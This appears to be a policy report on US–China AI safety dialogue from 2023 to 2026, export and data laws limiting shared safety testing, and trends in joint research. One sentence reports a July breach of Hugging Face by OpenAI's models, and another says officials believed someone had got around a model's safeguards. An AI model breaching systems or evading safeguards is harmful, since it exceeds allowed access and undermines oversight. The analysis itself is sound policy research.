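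Six months later the US and Chinese governments met alone in Geneva, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed near San Francisco the previous November. Their accounts of the meeting had little in common. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the US National Security Council called the discussions "candid and constructive" and said that American envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. The Chinese government said that its representatives had rebuked the US over "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

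Of the six meetings, Geneva most supports the view that the controls damage safety talks. Chinese officials raised the restrictions at a meeting about AI risk and then said so publicly. But American commentators often blame the poor result on mismatched delegations. The White House and the State Department sent technology specialists, while the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. A diplomat whose job is relations with the United States will probably raise the main grievances in that relationship whatever the meeting is about, and may have little to say about testing models.

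This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the controls as a cause. Beijing chose whom to send, and it may have sent a diplomat because it saw the meeting as another argument about American restrictions. On 14 May 2024, the day of the talks, Biden also announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods, so Chinese officials had more than the controls to complain about.

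The clearest result of the Biden years came that November in Lima, Peru, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence", the American slogan for strict controls on a few technologies. The Commerce Department had tightened the controls about a week earlier by telling TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to stop supplying certain AI chips to Chinese customers.

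The statement only confirmed what both governments already intended, so the two presidents could agree to it even though their officials were no longer discussing nuclear arms control. China had suspended those talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the United States issued its largest set of chip rules that year. China retaliated by banning mineral exports but did not withdraw the nuclear statement.

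### The gap of 2025 and the Beijing summit

The two governments then held no dedicated talks on AI for more than a year, during which the controls were both loosened and tightened. No talks followed in the autumn of 2025 after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip, which suggests that relaxing the controls was not enough to bring Beijing back. The dispute escalated in September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments shelved these measures in a trade truce at the end of October.

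The change of president explains the gap at least as well as the chip controls do. The Trump administration took office with little enthusiasm for international agreements on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it declined to sign a statement that China signed, so for part of that year China was, at least formally, more willing than the United States to join such agreements.

Trump and Xi ended the gap in May 2026, when they agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI. They also agreed to set up a Board of Trade to work on tariffs and market access. These agreements did not produce a truce over technology, and by early June the US Commerce Department had moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, who replied that Washington had "repeatedly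 abused export controls" in the name of national security.

In August China moved from complaints to retaliation. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) lists tighter export controls on drones and their components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and measures against six American organisations, all in response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. Although Beijing was clearly ready to retaliate over technology, it did not refuse to discuss AI, and the two governments discussed it less than seven weeks later.

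### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said four days later that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their regular economic and trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

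In saying "first," the ministry left out Geneva, unless it meant only the first under the trade consultations. AI was the only subject in Geneva, so a Chinese official who wanted to complain about chips had to do it there. The September consultations also covered tariffs and the trade truce, so each side could raise its grievances in other parts of the talks. That may be why negotiators who deal with trade disputes all the time could leave chips out of a conversation about AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the September talks, were not AI specialists either, which counts against blaming Geneva's failure on the choice of delegates.

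Xi began a state visit to Washington three days after the Manhattan meeting. Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described almost the same outcome but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

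These were promises to keep talking, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The details were due in November. The state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), cited a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been short in September and that the next session would take up specific problems. The account's suggestions, which did not include chips, were a common scale for grading risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries.

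### New curbs three days before Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech about the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises his position as continued competition combined with joint work to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as expecting the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That exchange would have been a real advance, because the two governments had only held talks until then and test methods are more sensitive.

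Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent was closely involved in both the AI talks and the rule. He led the talks for the United States, and Global Times, citing Politico, reported that he had also pushed the rule through. The same report cites an American press release saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the Commerce Department to write it. Beijing therefore had to discuss AI safety with an official who was restricting its access to chips that same week, even if an agenda could list the two subjects separately.

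China's government protested at once. On 17 November the Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The Commerce Ministry said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also asked the United States to return to "consultation and cooperation". In the reported statements, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue, although The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the chip dispute might affect it.

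The next day Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office in 2013, and the two men embraced. CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks at their talks on 19 November or in China's published account of the meeting. Xi did say the countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation, which NDTV took as a veiled reference to the new rule. Bessent said afterwards that the spying allegations around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had helped prompt the new curbs, had not come up either.

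Trump had softened his chip policy for the summit. American media reported that he had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Upcoming talks can therefore affect the controls, which makes it harder to judge the controls' effect on talks by comparing dates. We can't infer from a friendly meeting after a mild restriction how China would have reacted to a harsh one.

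Bessent is the only source for the summit's main AI outcome. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese version is vaguer. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control".

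Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to hold anyone to. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Czech for "An algorithm must not decide on life and death") points out that Washington has not explained what counts as involving a human. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once, or that a commander must confirm every strike. The article adds that China's Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The two governments may have agreed to a rule, or Xi may have expressed a general sentiment that Bessent took for a rule.

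### The session due on 27 November

The detailed work was planned for eight days after the summit. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to begin") that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the session as due that month. So neither side had publicly cancelled it in the week after the new chip rule appeared.

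It is unclear whether the session took place or, if it did, whether anyone raised chips. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. They may have met quietly or postponed the session. A postponement would not necessarily break the September agreement, since UDN gives the deadline as the fourth quarter of the year and Xinhua gives it as November.

Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, had already told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Chinese officials could see Trump administration officials fighting each other and "don't really know who they can talk to". Chip policy could therefore harm the talks even if no one in Beijing decided to punish Washington. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for moving too slowly on Nvidia's exports, and a Chinese negotiator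 might reasonably wait to see which officials would still be in charge.

By early December, China had not announced any retaliation specifically for the November rule. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, without announcing anything new. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, but added, "We do have many options." The two countries also kept talking about other subjects, and their officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

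Relations worsened again within days. The United States announced new tariffs of up to 20%, and China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond, according to The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*. On 30 November, China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components. The next day, the Commerce Ministry again criticized the limits on remote access to chips, saying they were meant to suppress Chinese AI. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports both events without linking them. The robot controls could be a delayed response to the chip rule, a response to the tariffs, or neither, since China cited national security as its reason.

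### Why the talks revived in 2026

If Triolo is right that looser controls would build confidence, talks should follow a relaxation, and the Beijing agreement did come four months after the new H200 policy. But that policy delivered little, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Perhaps the gesture mattered more than the chips, but the H20 relaxation of 2025 was also a gesture, and no AI talks came of it that year.

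Alarm about AI itself fits the timing better. The Mythos announcement, which MacCarthy and Schonander call the turning point, came a month before the Beijing summit. In July, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed how one country might mistake an accident in the other for an attack. The incident channel in the September agreement also fits, because two worried governments would want one and it has no obvious connection with chips. The case still rests mainly on the timing of these events, because China's leaders have said little in public about why they agreed.

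Bessent said that China negotiated because it was behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also pointed to the American lead, saying that Trump's confidence in it "gives him more leeway" to approve AI discussions. Chan may be right about Trump, but this does not explain Beijing's decision.

The general improvement in relations is another possible explanation for the talks. In the same months, the two governments extended their trade truce, set up the Board of Trade and held military talks, and a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Xi has his own reason to want calm, because he faces a major Communist Party congress in 2027. Better relations can explain why Beijing was ready to discuss difficult subjects with Washington, and the incidents can explain why AI was one of them. Neither explanation depends on a change in the chip controls, which became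 tighter between June and November while the talks became more ambitious.

### What Beijing links to what

Beijing sometimes suspends talks on one subject because of a dispute over another. When China suspended climate talks with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also cancelled several kinds of military talks. These included meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which the two countries' armed forces discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The US and Chinese presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023.

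The maritime meetings went ahead in 2026 during the dispute over chips. The US and Chinese militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The meeting opened two days after the new chip rule and was still under way when Trump and Xi met. Officials had also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

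China seems to respond differently to disputes over Taiwan and over technology restrictions. It cut off security talks over Taiwan in 2022 and again in July 2024. It has mostly answered technology restrictions with its own restrictions on gallium and germanium, rare earths or drones, probably because these hurt the United States more. Within weeks of China's rare earth controls of October 2025, Washington had shelved its rule on subsidiaries. Cancelling talks about AI accidents would put much less pressure on American officials, and China would also lose the warnings it could get from those talks.

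This pattern may not last. The AI dialogue is now part of the same consultations as the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, so a collapse of one could end the other even if nobody meant to link them. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill before Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross "a pretty big red line for China". Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter controls on AI chips.

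### How much six meetings can show

The United States tightened its chip controls within about two weeks of three of the six meetings: Bletchley, Lima and Shenzhen. China attended all three and agreed to something each time. A new restriction therefore doesn't always stop cooperation, but it could still have a large effect. If a recent restriction made China refuse half the time, the chance of three acceptances in a row would still be about 12% (½ × ½ × ½). Even if China refused 63% of the time, the chance would be about 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so three acceptances are too few to rule out a refusal rate that high.

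The calculation is generous because it treats the three meetings as fair tests. All three took place at international gatherings that China had other reasons to attend. Lima and Shenzhen were the sites of annual summits of Asia-Pacific leaders. China hosted the one in Shenzhen, so snubbing Trump there would have spoiled Xi's own event. The calculation also includes only meetings that happened, so it would miss the damage if the controls discouraged a second round after Geneva.

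Chinese officials' statements are not a much better measure. Spokespeople accused the United States of abusing export controls in June, before the successful September talks, and again in November, before the summit. If officials make the same complaint whether or not they later cooperate, the complaint in Geneva is weaker evidence of damage than it first appears.

Working sessions between officials are a more sensitive test of the controls' effect than summits, since a government can postpone one without embarrassing its president, but there are few to judge from. Chinese officials used the Geneva session to protest, and in September they apparently did not raise chips. The session planned for 27 November would have been a third, harder test, because it came soon after a new restriction and was supposed to cover how each country tests its models. If it was postponed, the new tariffs announced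 that same week would be as plausible a cause as the chip rule.

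## What export and data law allows researchers to share

American export rules cover knowledge as well as hardware, so they can affect people who only want to share a research result. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations include a list of controlled items, but an American item that is not on the list may still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

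These items include goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS can control an unpublished process for making an advanced chip as well as the chip itself, so an engineer can break the rules by describing that process in an email or conversation. No entry on the list covers AI safety as a subject, and Cremean finds that regulators have been slow to control AI software of any kind. This law usually affects safety researchers when their work involves something that BIS controls for another reason, such as how to grow a pathogen, or when a research partner is on the Entity List.

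### Published work and fundamental research

The regulations don't cover published information, apart from a few exceptions such as certain encryption software. Information counts as published once it is available to the public, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website, and anyone can freely pass it on. The exclusion also covers drafts, so an American author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a Chinese co-author without a licence, as long as the author intends it to become public if a journal accepts it.

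A similar exclusion covers fundamental research, which the regulations define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to check it for trade secrets, but not if the sponsor can block publication.

These exclusions cover most of what safety researchers write, but they depend on an intention to publish, and researchers sometimes withhold a result because it is dangerous. Suppose a team finds a prompt that makes several models explain how to attack a power grid. Export law does not apply if the team posts the prompt online, but the team may need a licence if it acts more responsibly and sends the prompt privately to a blacklisted Chinese developer so that the developer can fix its model.

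The exclusion for fundamental research also covers only a project's results, not the controlled material that goes into it. A university therefore cannot give a Chinese partner an unpublished method for producing a controlled virus just because they plan to publish the experiment.

### Visitors and blacklisted laboratories

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is legally a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing someone a document can count as a release. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, or to anything a researcher could send to the person's home country without a licence. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore do publishable AI safety research at an American university, but may need a licence to read unpublished methods for producing certain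 pathogens.

Most entries on the Entity List require a licence for every item under the regulations that an American sends to the listed organisation, including ordinary software that anyone else in China could receive freely. BIS usually presumes that it will refuse the licence. But an entry does not forbid Americans to meet the organisation's scientists, read their papers or download their models. Americans can also write papers with those scientists, because publishable research is outside the regulations.

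In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. BIS linked both organisations to the modernisation of China's military. Both had also taken part in international safety work. In May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to publish how they would assess and manage severe risks. In March 2024, the academy co-hosted a Track Two meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross.

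The listings did not make any of this illegal, but they made further cooperation lopsided. Zhipu can send its test results to an American institute, because American export law does not restrict what Americans receive, but the institute needs a licence to send back its unpublished testing software. A Chinese partner might reasonably conclude that only its side is sharing anything.

US export rules make a separate exception for work on technical standards. After the United States put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies held back from standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they could not tell whether a technical discussion counted as an export. BIS introduced the exception for Huawei in 2020 and extended it to other listed organisations in 2022. Americans may now release less sensitive technology and software to listed organisations without a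 licence while developing a standard that will be published. A method for testing AI models could qualify. An American institute might therefore be able to discuss a draft method with the Beijing academy in a standards committee, but need a licence to send the same draft privately.

### From model weights to running models

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Biden administration's export framework of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but not those of open models. The Trump administration does not enforce the framework, so in practice no general control on weights applies. A developer would still need a licence to send closed weights to a listed laboratory, as it would for any other software.

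The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone went further, because it restricted use by people who would never hold the weights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with its cybersecurity abilities blocked. Its licence requirement included any "deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why he thought the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already public software flaws, and argued that other available models could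 find them too.

Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

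The British AI Security Institute had the most to lose. In April it was the only non-American government body to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The June letter contained no exception for allied governments, so under its terms the institute's testers needed a licence. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain lobbied for an exemption and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance". Neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have said whether the testers lost access in June.

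In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown question whether existing law supports the order. Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the agency's website, remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

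Whether remote use of a model counts as an export matters for safety work because most outside testing consists of sending questions to a running model and reading the answers. A developer can open a model to foreign testers whenever it likes if remote use is not an export, but if it is, the Commerce Department can stop the testing with a letter, without publishing criteria or waiting for a new rule.

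### Chinese and American limits on data

China restricts what its researchers can send abroad. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation has to pass a government security assessment before it exports "important" data, meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Regulators relaxed these rules in March 2024. Organisations can now export data from academic cooperation without an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data, and they need not treat data as important until the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly.

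The state-secrets law is harder to work with. A revision that took effect in May 2024 added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if a public body leaked them. A scientist at a state laboratory who has tested a model for a ministry may not be able to tell whether the results are work secrets, and asking for permission to share them risks a refusal.

China's 2021 rules on software flaws could also affect incident reports. They forbid people to share information about undisclosed vulnerabilities in network products with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. If officials count AI models as network products, a Chinese laboratory that found a flaw in an American model could tell the developer but not an American safety institute. The developer could then choose whether to tell the institute.

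The main American limit on data is a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. It restricts transactions that would give Chinese organisations bulk sensitive data about Americans, even with names removed. Genetic data counts as bulk when it covers more than 100 people, and health records when they cover more than 10,000. The rule mainly covers sales of data and contracts with employees, investors and suppliers. Research exchanges without payment are generally outside it, and federally funded work is exempt. Most safety tests use no personal records, so the rule should rarely stop one, but it could apply to a project that used patient data or the chat logs of real users.

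### Planning a joint test for biological risk

Suppose an American institute and a Beijing laboratory want to test whether AI models would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. They plan to write questions together, put them to several models and publish the results. The table gives a plausible reading of US export law for each part of the project. A lawyer would want to know much more, and the table does not cover Chinese law.

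| Part of the project | Beijing partner not on the Entity List | Beijing partner on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| The joint paper | Free to share | Free to share |
| Test questions they will publish | Free, unless they use controlled material that is still unpublished | The same |
| Test questions they will keep secret | Licence if they reveal how to produce a controlled pathogen; otherwise usually free | Licence probably needed |
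| Weights of an open model | Free | Free |
| Weights of a closed American model | Unclear | Licence needed |
| Rented compute | Free if the Americans run the test; otherwise unclear | The same, with a greater risk of refusal |
| A visiting Chinese researcher | Free for publishable work; licence for controlled technology | The same, but unpublished material may count as sent to the laboratory |
| The incident log | Unclear | Licence probably needed for unpublished technical details |

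The test questions are the hardest part to plan. Questions drawn from textbooks and published papers are free to share, but they may not measure much, because the models have probably read the same sources. A better test would ask about the practical knowledge that virologists learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. An unpublished answer key to those questions could amount to controlled technology. The partners could remove the legal problem by publishing the key, but that would give it to the people they are worried about. It would also spoil the test, since developers would eventually train their models on the answers.

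It is unclear whether researchers can share closed weights with an unlisted partner. BIS is not enforcing its one general control on them, but the Commerce Department has shown that it can restrict a particular model overnight. The partners can avoid the question by testing open models, including Chinese ones. If they also want to test a closed model, the American institute could run the test questions itself and send only the scores, but the Beijing laboratory would then be relying on results it cannot check.

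The partners face a similar choice over compute. If the American institute rents the chips and runs the test in the United States, it exports nothing. If the Beijing scientists log in to the institute's account, the old advisory opinions suggest that they are not receiving an export, but the June 2026 order suggests that they are. If their laboratory rents advanced American chips at a data centre in a third country, it has to consider the November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of such data centres, and a non-profit laboratory may not be able to tell whether it counts as a company.

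The visitor from Beijing could help design the study and analyse results that the team intends to publish. Her hosts would have to keep her away from any controlled methods in the answer key. If she still works for a listed laboratory, a cautious host would assume that whatever she reads has reached her employer. She also needs a visa, which a different department decides on separately.

The incident log is difficult because nobody knows in advance what it will contain. A line recording that a model refused a question is harmless. But if a model produces a working, previously unpublished method for making a virus more dangerous, the Americans might need a licence to send a log containing that method. The Beijing laboratory would have to consider China's rules on important data, and its rules on software flaws if the log also described a way around a model's safeguards. The partners could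 agree to warn each other with a short form that gives the date, the model, the type of danger and the seriousness, but omits the method so that neither side could reproduce the failure.

The plan with the fewest legal problems is for each side to put the same published questions to its own models, on its own computers, and then exchange scores. This closely resembles Sheehan's proposal for safety work "in parallel". Even a listed laboratory could take part, and no chips, weights or secrets would cross a border. The law makes it difficult for the two sides to cooperate closely enough to check each other's work.

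### Caution beyond the law

Institutions often restrict researchers far more than the law requires. In May 2019, days after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within about a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The law had not changed; the IEEE had misjudged it. The IEEE was able to ask the government for clarification, but a small safety organisation might not think that worth the trouble.

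The penalties help explain this caution. A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Penalties for universities have been much milder. Princeton University, for example, agreed in 2021 to pay $54,000 for shipping samples of an animal pathogen abroad without licences. But a university lawyer may be blamed for approving an unlawful exchange and gets no credit for approving a useful one, so the safe choice is to advise against an exchange even when it is probably legal.

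Governments can also restrict sharing without using the law. The British institute did not receive Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, before its release on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the US government had asked developers including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models from the institute. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days before that release, so either the request came later or OpenAI did not act on it at once. The US government reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. All three accounts rely on British newspaper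 reports, and Anthropic has not confirmed its reasons.

The request was not an export control, and Anthropic could in principle have refused it. But Anthropic had lost two products to an export order in June, less than three months earlier, so it had good reason to comply. That order may therefore have reduced sharing even after the government relaxed it. A developer unwilling to show a model to Britain under this kind of pressure is also unlikely to show it to China, even if the regulations allow it.

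Nobody appears to have measured how much safety work institutions have abandoned out of caution. Projects dropped on a lawyer's informal advice leave no record, unlike refused licences. Co-authored papers are easier to count, but they exclude joint work that was never meant to be published.

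## Joint research between American and Chinese scientists

Export law lets Americans write publishable papers with Chinese colleagues, even those at blacklisted laboratories. If joint papers have become rarer, something other than a legal ban has discouraged people from writing them. Researchers can count these papers using databases that record authors' institutions.

### Counts of joint papers on AI safety

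In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used a public database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University to measure how often Americans co-wrote AI safety papers with scientists in each foreign country each year. A paper by American, Chinese and British scientists counts once for China and once for Britain. China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017 and kept that position, but most American safety papers had no foreign author.

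The figures stop at 2022 because Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. The first chip rules appeared in October 2022, and a paper usually takes months to write and publish, so almost all the work they counted was under way before the rules existed. Their data can't show whether joint work on safety fell afterwards. Newer data could extend the series, but nobody appears to have published an update.

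The count also covers much more than research into dangerous AI. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the observatory trained a machine learning model to identify articles on safety, security and related concerns, using a very broad definition. It found about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Of these, 30% had an American author and 12% had a Chinese author. The figures are estimates and exclude articles published only in Chinese.

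Joint work on AI as a whole is much larger. Chinese and American researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). But Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China (2026) that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019, which was three years before the first chip rules.

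### Why joint papers fell before 2022

Collaboration also fell outside AI. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that China's international collaborations dropped sharply in 2021, most of all with the United States. It attributes most of the drop to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars in the United States working with colleagues in China, citing a decline in the number of authors who listed institutions in both countries. In 2020, visas for Chinese students had fallen to a tenth of their pre-pandemic level.

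American scientists also mention the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018 and mainly affected scholars of Chinese descent. It ended in 2022, but the fear it caused has lasted. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities".

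These causes overlap in time, but they should affect different kinds of joint work.

| Possible cause | When it began | Joint work it should reduce most |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigations | 2018 | Work by scholars in the United States with personal or professional ties to China |
| Visa limits | By 2019 | Work that depends on Chinese students and visitors in the United States |
| The pandemic | 2020 | Chinese work with every foreign country |
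| Entity List | A different date for each institution | Work with listed institutions |
| Chip rules | October 2022 | Work in China that needs many advanced chips |
| American funding rules | 2025 | Work by Americans with government grants |

Joint research between American and Chinese scientists began to decline before the 2022 chip export controls, though the controls could have made the decline steeper. A simple comparison of joint papers before and after 2022 would therefore overstate their effect. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) links the decline to geopolitics and notes that few studies have measured it.

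### Joint papers at blacklisted universities

The Entity List offers a better chance of measuring an effect, because BIS added Chinese universities to it at different times. In *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Lu and Xiao (2025) studied the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities with close historical ties to China's defence industry. They collected about 350,000 co-authored papers by scientists there. The number of joint papers with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while the numbers with other Chinese institutions and with other foreign countries kept growing until 2023.

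The pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the decline in joint research, since it should have reduced work with French or Russian colleagues too. Lu and Xiao blame American sanctions but say they have not yet quantified the effect.

The dates don't fit Lu and Xiao's explanation well. They write that two universities in Harbin joined the list in May 2019, but the Commerce Department announced those listings in May 2020. Because papers take time to appear, a fall that began straight after 2019 probably started too early for the listings to have caused it. Two of the other universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, had been on the list since 2001, and the group's joint papers with Americans still grew for more than a decade. So a listing does not by itself end joint research, though it may have frightened American universities more in 2020 than in 2001.

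Lu and Xiao also don't compare the listed universities with similar Chinese universities that were never listed. Scientists at the unlisted universities faced the same visa limits, and their American colleagues feared the same investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint papers fell from 1,000 a year to 600 at listed universities and from 1,000 to 750 at unlisted ones. Joint papers at the listed universities would probably have fallen to 750 without the listing, so the listing would have reduced them by another 150, or a fifth of the remaining 750.

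This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, only works if joint papers would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the listing. BIS lists universities because of their military work, which American scientists might have started avoiding anyway. A careful study would therefore match listed and unlisted universities by size and field, and check that their numbers of joint papers followed similar trends before the listing. It could also track their papers with European partners, which an American listing should affect less.

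The chip rules took effect for all of China at once, so measuring their effect requires a different comparison, such as one between fields. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) sorts up to 24 subjects into three groups by military usefulness and tracks Chinese collaboration in each from 2018 to 2022. Researchers could similarly sort AI safety papers by how much computing power the work needed. If the chip rules reduced collaboration, joint work that needed many chips in China should have fallen more than theoretical work. The opposite is also possible, because a Chinese team short of chips has a good reason to look for an American partner who has them.

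### Funding rules that use the Entity List

The Entity List may soon affect joint papers much more directly. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, announced a ban on working with organisations on several government lists. The BIS Entity List is one of them, according to Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026). Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026) reports that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees.

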